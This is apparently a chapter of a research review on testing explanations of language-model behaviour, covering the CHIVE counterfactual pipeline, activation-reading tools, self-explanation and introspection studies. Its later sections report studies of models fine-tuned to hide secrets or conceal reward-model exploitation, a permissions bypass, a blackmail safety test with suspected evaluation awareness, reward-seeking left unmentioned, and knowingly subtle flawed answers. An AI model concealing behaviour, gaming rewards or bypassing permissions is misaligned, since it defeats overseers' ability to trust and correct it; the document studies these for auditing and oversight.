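CHIVE, which stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, automates this kind of work. Karvonen and colleagues published it in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. Sample. The pipeline runs the target on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads the responses and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected they are. CHIVE keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses. For each one, the screening model writes the yes/no question that will measure it.
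3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and learns how often the behaviour occurred. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments, then writes a report on the causes it found and the hypotheses it rejected.
4. Verify. A separate judge, also a language model, reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the report. For the evaluation data, CHIVE averages five of these scores and keeps investigations that reach 8.

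Screening took the most human effort. Given only written criteria, the screening model flagged dull and repetitive behaviours, so Karvonen and colleagues reviewed its choices over many rounds and built a pool of 185 worked examples. The behaviours in the data therefore reflect the researchers' sense of what is surprising and aren't a random sample of what the targets get wrong.

An investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating and judging models. About half pays for the experiments, and most of the rest pays for the five verification scores.

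### A misread function

The earlier example of code with parameters named `max` and `min` comes from the most fully documented investigation. The code is a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in a 50-line animation script. It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With `max` = 10 and `min` = 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the results run from 2 to 11. When asked to explain the script, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, traced these operations correctly but said the results run from 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

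| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
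| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Renaming both parameters cut the mistakes from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, which shows that the names matter. Changing either name alone nearly eliminated the mistakes, so an investigator who had tried only `max` would have blamed that word and overlooked `min`. Much of the error returned with the names `upper` and `lower`, which suggests that Gemma responds more to the names' meaning, as a pair of limits, than to the particular words. The rest of the script seems to have no effect.

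The agent's report is less reliable than these measurements. It lists the last row under refuted hypotheses. The agent had asked whether Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug in order to seem helpful, and it took the remaining 43% error rate as evidence against this. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, a fall of about four standard errors with 30 responses on each side. The request clearly has an effect, perhaps because it makes Gemma check its answer more carefully. The report also seems to count every response without the mistake as a correct description of the range, although the yes/no question doesn't distinguish correct descriptions from responses that never summarise the range.

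Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the reports to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they take their evaluation labels only from the measured rates.

### Turning experiments into claims

A language model selects up to two edits from each investigation that reveal the cause and up to two that looked promising but had little effect. Each becomes a claim that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, the thresholds described earlier. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The claim about removing the rest of the script is false. The edit involving the request to find bugs changed the rate by 44 points, which is between the thresholds, so it yields no claim.

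The false claims are harder to spot than random edits would be, because the investigating agent selected each of them as worth testing. A second language model describes every edit without being shown its result, so the wording can't reveal the answer.

The investigations of Gemma produced 4,433 claims, and 1,294 passed the filters. The requirement that the mechanism be concrete removed the most claims. It excludes explanations such as "when a story has these three elements, the model tends to choose this name". The two checks on the edits described earlier, for recurring effects and single changes, removed far fewer. The remaining claims concern strong effects with a single cause that someone can put into words. Behaviour that comes from many weak influences is missing, as is behaviour too rare to shift by 50 points. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their main tests on all 4,433 claims and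 reached the same conclusions, but even that larger set has no effects between 15 and 50 points.

### Predicting the result without running the experiment

These claims make it possible to test whether looking inside a model helps to explain it. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main test, judges each claim either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools, which turn the target's activations into words:

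- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary, each with a short description.

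The score is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma with predictors from three developers.

| Predictor has access to | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
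| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues found the same on a second target, Qwen3-8B, and with two to ten tool calls per claim. They also had another model optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. The margin of error in a similar comparison in the paper is about 0.02, so this test would probably have detected a gain much larger than that.

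The predictors did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "no effect". As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Two examples show why this shift helps in some cases and hurts in others. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. Opus correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect. In the second, Gemma was given the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and made up a story about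 the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. The NLA's description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so Opus again predicted no effect, this time wrongly.

A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked whether the tools did more harm by suggesting wrong causes or by missing the right one. The drift towards "no effect" suggests missing the right cause was the bigger problem, at least for the NLA. But wrong causes were suggested too. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which no one had asked about, because the name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly ruled out the default setting as the cause.

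A predictor must determine whether a particular feature of the prompt causes the behaviour. The tools almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. The NLA's output stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 true claims analysed. Vaguer hints of the link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

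Other work gives more reasons to be cautious about descriptions of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, so a correct answer may tell a reader of the transcript nothing new. Accurate reconstruction of activations also doesn't show that the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA whose training began with implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as accurately as other NLAs, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

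### Models with a planted secret

Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had worked in auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide something and an investigator tries to find out what it is. In one game, models are trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that follow a secret instruction encoded in the prompt, the gain was smaller, from 52% to 59%.

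In a harder game, the target had learnt to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that agents with an NLA could work out the root cause of this behaviour without seeing any of the target's training data, but that SAEs didn't reliably help.

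*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found mixed gains in such games, although the CHIVE paper, which cites it, describes the gains as clear. The study tested an investigating agent with different tools on 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. For models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learnt from example conversations. The best tool, which needed no access to the target's internals, used a helper model to write varied openings for the target to continue. It raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. The study also found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the agent, which might use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from the noise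 or fail to turn it into a hypothesis.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, secrets fine-tuned into a model are easier to find because they stand out. If the secret word is "tree", the idea of a tree may be active when the model begins a reply, even though the prompt never mentions trees. With `randomNum`, the words `max` and `min` are in the prompt, so we would expect the activations to represent them, and the hard part is connecting those names to the mistake.

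This is plausible, and it fits the near absence of causal statements in the NLA's output. But the two kinds of test also measure different things. The goal of an auditing game is to find what a model is hiding, and ordinary conversation with the model reveals little about that. CHIVE tests whether a proposed cause is the real one, and the predictor can usually see that cause in the transcript. Testing a fine-tuned model with CHIVE's questions would help show how much of the difference comes from the fine-tuning and how much from the type of question.

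### Are the tools for generating hypotheses?

Tools that read activations can be defended as a way to generate hypotheses, which people should then test in other ways. If that is their purpose, a test of prediction measures the wrong thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend roughly this use for NLAs and give a good example. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left untranslated, and they later found such examples in the data. They doubt they could have thought of the right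 question to ask an activation oracle.

In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the cause from the behaviour alone. They described the behaviour in four case studies from the NLA paper without giving its cause. They then asked two older models, whose training data predates that paper, for the five most likely causes, ten times each. The table shows how often the cause reported in the NLA paper was the first guess and, in brackets, how often it was among the first three.

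| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | 9 of 10 (10) | 3 of 10 (6) |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and reports the right one | 10 of 10 (10) | 10 of 10 (10) |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | 2 of 10 (8) | 7 of 10 (10) |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | 10 of 10 (10) | 6 of 10 (10) |

Four cases is a small sample, and the people who described the behaviours already knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. The rhyming case also revisits an older finding, that a model plans its rhyme in advance, so the guessing models may have read about it. Still, the reply holds if the right cause usually appears on a list short enough to test. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model would nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. The hard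 part is then picking the right one, which is the skill their test measures.

How much this matters depends on how hard a guess is to check. Renaming two parameters is easy, but searching a company's training data is not, so a tool that moved the right hypothesis from fifth place to first could save a lot of work. But ranking hypotheses correctly is again a matter of discrimination, and the tools showed no benefit there. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can generate useful hypotheses in other settings, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for strange descriptions when nobody has yet noticed a problem.

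### Training a model to predict itself

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself. They presented each claim as a follow-up question in the model's own conversation, asking it to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour.

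On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved at a task they hadn't trained on. In one version, a user describes a moral dilemma and adds an opinion about who is in the wrong, and the model has to say whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still rarely answered yes, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

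Training the models to explain themselves in their own words, in full reports like the one on `randomNum`, worked less well. To test the explanations, Karvonen and colleagues gave them to simulators, other models that judged the same kind of claims with and without the explanation. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, including Opus 4.8. The trained models had learnt to name specific causes and edits confidently, but they were often wrong. A strong simulator can already predict fairly well from the transcript, so trusting a bad explanation can reduce its accuracy more than a weak simulator's.

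A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks, or it may have learnt from the training data how it tends to behave. To separate the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so they found no evidence of privileged access. Earlier studies disagree about whether models have it, and the null result may have occurred because privileged access only shows up with more training data, once both models have learnt the target's general tendencies.

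A later experiment suggests the opposite. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or flattered the user. Qwen scored a mean AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647. Privileged access could explain this gap, but the larger models may also have done badly partly because the training suited them poorly, since another outside model that only read the transcripts, without this training, scored 0.828. The study also provides little evidence about CHIVE's kind of question, because it used CHIVE's method only in a second stage of training, and Qwen had already reached 0.904 after the first stage, which used other kinds of questions.

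### Questions no prompt edit can settle

Anyone who can run the target can check CHIVE's claims directly, so predicting them has no practical use in itself. The test is meant to stand in for questions that nobody can check. Developers already use these tools on such questions in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues quote one such claim, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim describes a belief, but it is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and the tools gave no help with causal claims.

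Some claims of this type are very hard to test by editing the prompt. In one of the safety tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 is told that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In the transcript they present, the model doesn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning contains no suggestion that the situation might be a test. However, an NLA description includes the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Testing whether the model would have behaved as well if it had believed the scenario was real would ideally involve making the scenario fully convincing and changing nothing else. One of the CHIVE team notes in a commentary in the forum version that it is extremely difficult to write a realistic test that gives a model the chance to do serious harm.

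Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's readings indirectly. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in most tests than in ordinary use, and tended to appear less often when prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. They also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, by adding a chosen vector to its activations. These results are good evidence that the readings track whether the model suspects a test. They don't show that the suspicion caused the model to behave well. To show that, someone would have to change the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changed too.

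Changing activations directly is one way to attempt this. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number while a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The random vector works like a control edit, since it disturbs the model without making the intended change.

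Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied how a DeepSeek model judged moral dilemmas when given a suggestion that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of the model's verdicts from 72.3% to 62.5%, though only 113 of 500 responses acknowledged it. They used a trained module to find where the suggestion's influence might be located, then tested those locations in the original model by replacing some of its activations with those from a run without the suggestion. Replacing activations at the question itself, and at filler such as line breaks and punctuation, removed a substantial part of the influence.

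In both experiments, the researchers could also have deleted the reward or the suggestion from the prompt, so they knew what effect to look for. The blackmail test has no such reference, and adding a vector may change more than the model's suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools' readings as "suggestive evidence" and reporting separately what a reader could have learnt from the transcript alone.

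The commentary in the forum version raises a harder case, in which a model knowingly gives an answer with a flaw too subtle for people to notice. Every experiment in CHIVE begins with a yes/no question about whether the behaviour occurred. If no one can answer that question, researchers can't compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after an edit, and a reading of the model's activations may be the only sign that anything is wrong.

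## When a model explains itself

The argument from limited evidence concerned an outside guide, which would propose the same edit for many different targets because it can't tell them apart. When a language model explains its own decision, the guide and the target are the same model. The guide therefore has all the parameters that produced the decision, and a different target would mean a different guide. If outside guides struggle only because they lack knowledge of the target, a model should be good at finding changes that would reverse its own decisions.

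### Testing a model on its own rewrites

In the usual test, a model answers a question, rewrites the question so that it would give a different answer, and then answers the rewritten version. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven models and six datasets in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculates that a box of treats weighs 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer becomes 25, it raises the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The right answer is now 22, but when Llama gets the revised problem in a new conversation, it answers 26.

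The last step needs a fresh context. In this example, the old conversation contains the number 25, which the model could repeat. On one of the datasets, Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer to 67% of its rewrites in a fresh context and to 99% with the earlier turns in view. On another, the earlier turns lowered the figure from 90% to 77%. The fresh-context figure is the one that matters, because someone who acts on an explanation will later bring the model a new case without this history.

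For most models, fewer than 10% of rewrites of school maths problems were valid. This task is harder than one with two labels, where any large enough change in the right direction is sufficient, because the new answer had to be one particular number, between 1 and 10 above the old one.

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues measured minimality as well as validity, using the small datasets described earlier, for which they could run every possible input. Seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3, used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, a house's area and numbers of rooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million, and a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease. Each model then rewrote its inputs under two instructions, one to make any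 change that would reverse the prediction and the other to make the smallest such change.

Suppose a model rates a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, and would switch to low risk at 127 or below. If the model's explanation is "I would have predicted low risk at 110", it is valid but overshoots the threshold by 17 points. If the explanation gives 132 instead, the change is small, but a patient who reached that figure would still be rated high-risk.

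The models mostly gave answers like 110 when asked for any change and answers like 132 when asked for the smallest change. In the table, overshoot is the excess distance defined earlier, scaled so that 1 equals the distance across the whole dataset.

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rewrites, income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Rewrites that found a closest valid input, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
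| Valid rewrites, o3 | 100% | about 40% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid rewrites (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

The small overshoots in the last column make o3 look better than it is, because they cover only the rewrites that worked. A small edit works only if the original input was already close to the boundary, and then it can't overshoot by much.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the failures. Llama's failures on income prediction were mostly not due to erratic predictions, which would have left it no stable boundary to find. When the researchers repeated the predictions with 50 wordings of the question, 91.4% of its failed rewrites failed with every wording. They also tested whether the models could compare distances. Some of the weaker ones made mistakes, but o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

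Self-prediction seemed to be missing. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model made no explicit attempt to predict how it would classify the altered house, and it often referred to the boundary of some external model it could not examine. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

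DeepSeek-R1 was therefore in much the same position as a model explaining another model. It had the parameters that would determine its answer, but that did not mean it could predict what they would produce on a new input. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better, although the more capable models in this group had no clear advantage.

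### Larger models flip more of their own labels

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong effect of model size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. With each doubling in size, the share of rewrites that flipped the model's own label rose by about 12 percentage points. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce more valid rewrites, but their figures don't consistently support this. On two of their datasets, 90% and 67% of Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites were valid, compared with 33% and 6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

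These results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model can flip the label of a film review by replacing praise with criticism, which takes general knowledge of language. To flip a house-price prediction with a small change, it has to identify its own threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that larger models made more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the label. Larger models may therefore be better at interpreting reviews but no better at predicting their own outputs. Having another model of the same size write the edits would test this, but the study didn't include that comparison.

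The trade-off between validity and minimality appears here too. In one condition, the model first named the evidence behind its prediction and then edited only that evidence. These edits stayed closer to the original text and agreed better with the evidence people had marked, but they flipped fewer labels. They would look better to a reader but be less informative about the model. All three studies indicate that a self-written counterfactual is unreliable until someone tests it on the model.

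### Normalized simulatability gain

A more favourable result comes from a later study with the same first author. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, didn't require models to write counterfactuals. They had each model answer a question and explain its answer in ordinary language, then measured whether the explanation helped other language models predict its answers to similar questions. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

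NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Suppose a predictor forecasts the model's answers for 100 patients, getting 80 right without the explanation and 86 with it. The gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 60 to 66 would be 6 points out of a possible 40, an NSG of only 15%. The NSG measures net improvement, so the explanation might have corrected nine forecasts and spoiled three.

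The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. The second question in each pair came from the same dataset as the first and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Five language models served as predictors. Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Average NSG was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

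These results are compatible with the failures in the 2025 study. An explanation such as "the patient's age raised the risk" helps predict the model's output for many other patients, even if the model can't identify the age at which its prediction would change. Such explanations would be much less useful to a patient who wanted to know how far to lower their blood pressure.

Some explanations mislead predictors despite the average gains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong forecast. Reported rates ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, killing the men. An observer who trusted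 the stated principle would have expected it to continue again, and would have had no sign that the victims' sex mattered.

### Do people benefit too?

The predictors in that study were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people. They used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

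| Who predicts | Accuracy gain from the explanation |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | about 31 points |
| Stronger language model | about 15 points |
| 28 people | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |

The rows for language-model predictors average over explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. These predictors could apparently decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. The stronger predictor also had less room to improve.

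For people, two points is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both groups, but for people the evidence is stronger for an increase in confidence than for an increase in accuracy. Participants did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

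### Self-written and outside explanations

An explanation could help a predictor without containing any self-knowledge. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, any competent account of why such a patient might have it could be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also used only predictors from outside both families. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

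| Family | Own explanation | Outside explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations helped predictors more than outside models' explanations in every family, even when the outside models were stronger, and every 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. But outside explanations delivered 88% to 95% of the benefit. If predictors are wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, a three-point difference in NSG means less than one extra correct prediction per hundred. Most of what makes these explanations useful seems to be general knowledge about the task, which outside models also have.

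The source of the remaining advantage is also unclear. Reasoning models might benefit from access to their own working, but the Gemma models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may simply have learnt facts about themselves during training.

The comparison also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. It explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, but two models can agree about one patient while weighing age and cholesterol differently. An outside model given hundreds of the target's answers might explain the target better than the target explains itself, but this experiment doesn't test that.

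### The dispute over privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues used a test from *Looking Inward* (2024) to check for privileged access. They trained two models on the same claims about one of them. If the model that the claims describe predicts better than the other, it must be using something besides those claims.

In *Looking Inward*, self-trained models were better at predicting their own responses to hypothetical prompts, but the advantage disappeared in a task with hints planted in the prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a large advantage in a similar task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same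 data about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time. Before training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time, so any access it had to its own workings was of little use until it was trained.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models on CHIVE's claims and found no advantage. They are unsure why the results conflict. The kind of behaviour may matter. In the hint task, the target produces a single-letter answer in one pass through the network. A self-trained Qwen may be able to work out which letter it would choose without the hint, while Llama has to infer what Qwen has learned about, say, chemistry. CHIVE's claims concern how often a behaviour appears across many long responses, which is much harder to work out in one pass. This wouldn't explain why *Looking Inward* found no advantage with hints, though that experiment used different models. Training the Qwen and Llama pair on hint questions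 that need long answers would help settle the question.

The experiment with swapped explanations is compatible with CHIVE's result. The experiment shows that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model, while CHIVE's result shows that another model can learn to predict the target equally well from enough examples. Both would be true if the target's behaviour also revealed the specific information. The other model could then make up for lacking the target's self-knowledge by querying the target more.

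#### Similarity to the target

Even if a model trained to predict its own behavior clearly outperforms another model trained to predict it, the advantage might not come from predicting itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in how well they predict any target. Similarity could also explain the advantage, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that models predict similar models better in general, with no extra benefit when the target is the model itself. It interprets the self-prediction results as showing that a model has access to its own learned concepts, but not that it observes its own processing.

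A result from Li and colleagues fits this view. When they trained models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. This would help investigators, because they could then use a closely related model to explain the one they are studying.

#### How good is the outside observer?

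The size of any advantage a model has in explaining itself depends on which observer it is compared with. In the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B described earlier, an outside model that only read the transcripts beat both cross-trained models by a wide margin. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues for a stronger baseline than an imitator trained on a limited set of examples. It compares models' self-descriptions with predictions based on how other models behave, and concludes that the self-descriptions are largely generic.

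*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Earlier researchers had found that Llama-3.1-8B could learn to predict labels computed from its own activations, and took this as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these did at least as well as Llama. When they changed the labels so they no longer matched the text's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. Llama had probably been classifying the text rather than reading its own activations.

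Another test asks a model about a setting that the text reveals only indirectly. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model writes a sentence, then it and other models judge from the prompt and the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for grammar. Models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The same paper describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

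#### Which model does the explanation describe?

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations might describe how it used to behave. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to explain the original model, but it would be a serious fault in a model in use. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that trained explanations can follow the model's behaviour as it changes, even when the training labels stay fixed. In a controlled test with Qwen3-8B and hint questions, the researchers kept updating the labels so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least about 70% agreed, the explanations matched the current model better than the original. At 60% or less, they stopped matching either.

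## Describing neurons, features and circuits

A guide describes a component of the target, such as a neuron, by reading passages that activated it and looking for what they have in common. The activations are better evidence than a transcript because they are measurements of the component itself. But a large model has far too many components for people to check every description, so researchers usually have a language model grade the descriptions too.

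### Explain, then simulate

Bills and colleagues set the pattern in 2023, with GPT-4 as both author and grader. For each neuron, their method takes three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads passages along with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a description.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives the description and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
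3. Score. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If a is the true activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens in all the passages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²].

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the words "We met in March again". GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0 from the description "names of months". The score is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. If GPT-4 also predicted 5 for "again", the score would be 0.61.

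Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

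Even descriptions with high scores can be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons drawn at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, the study collected sentences containing words that fit the description and sentences on which the neuron was active. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the words the neurons responded to. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

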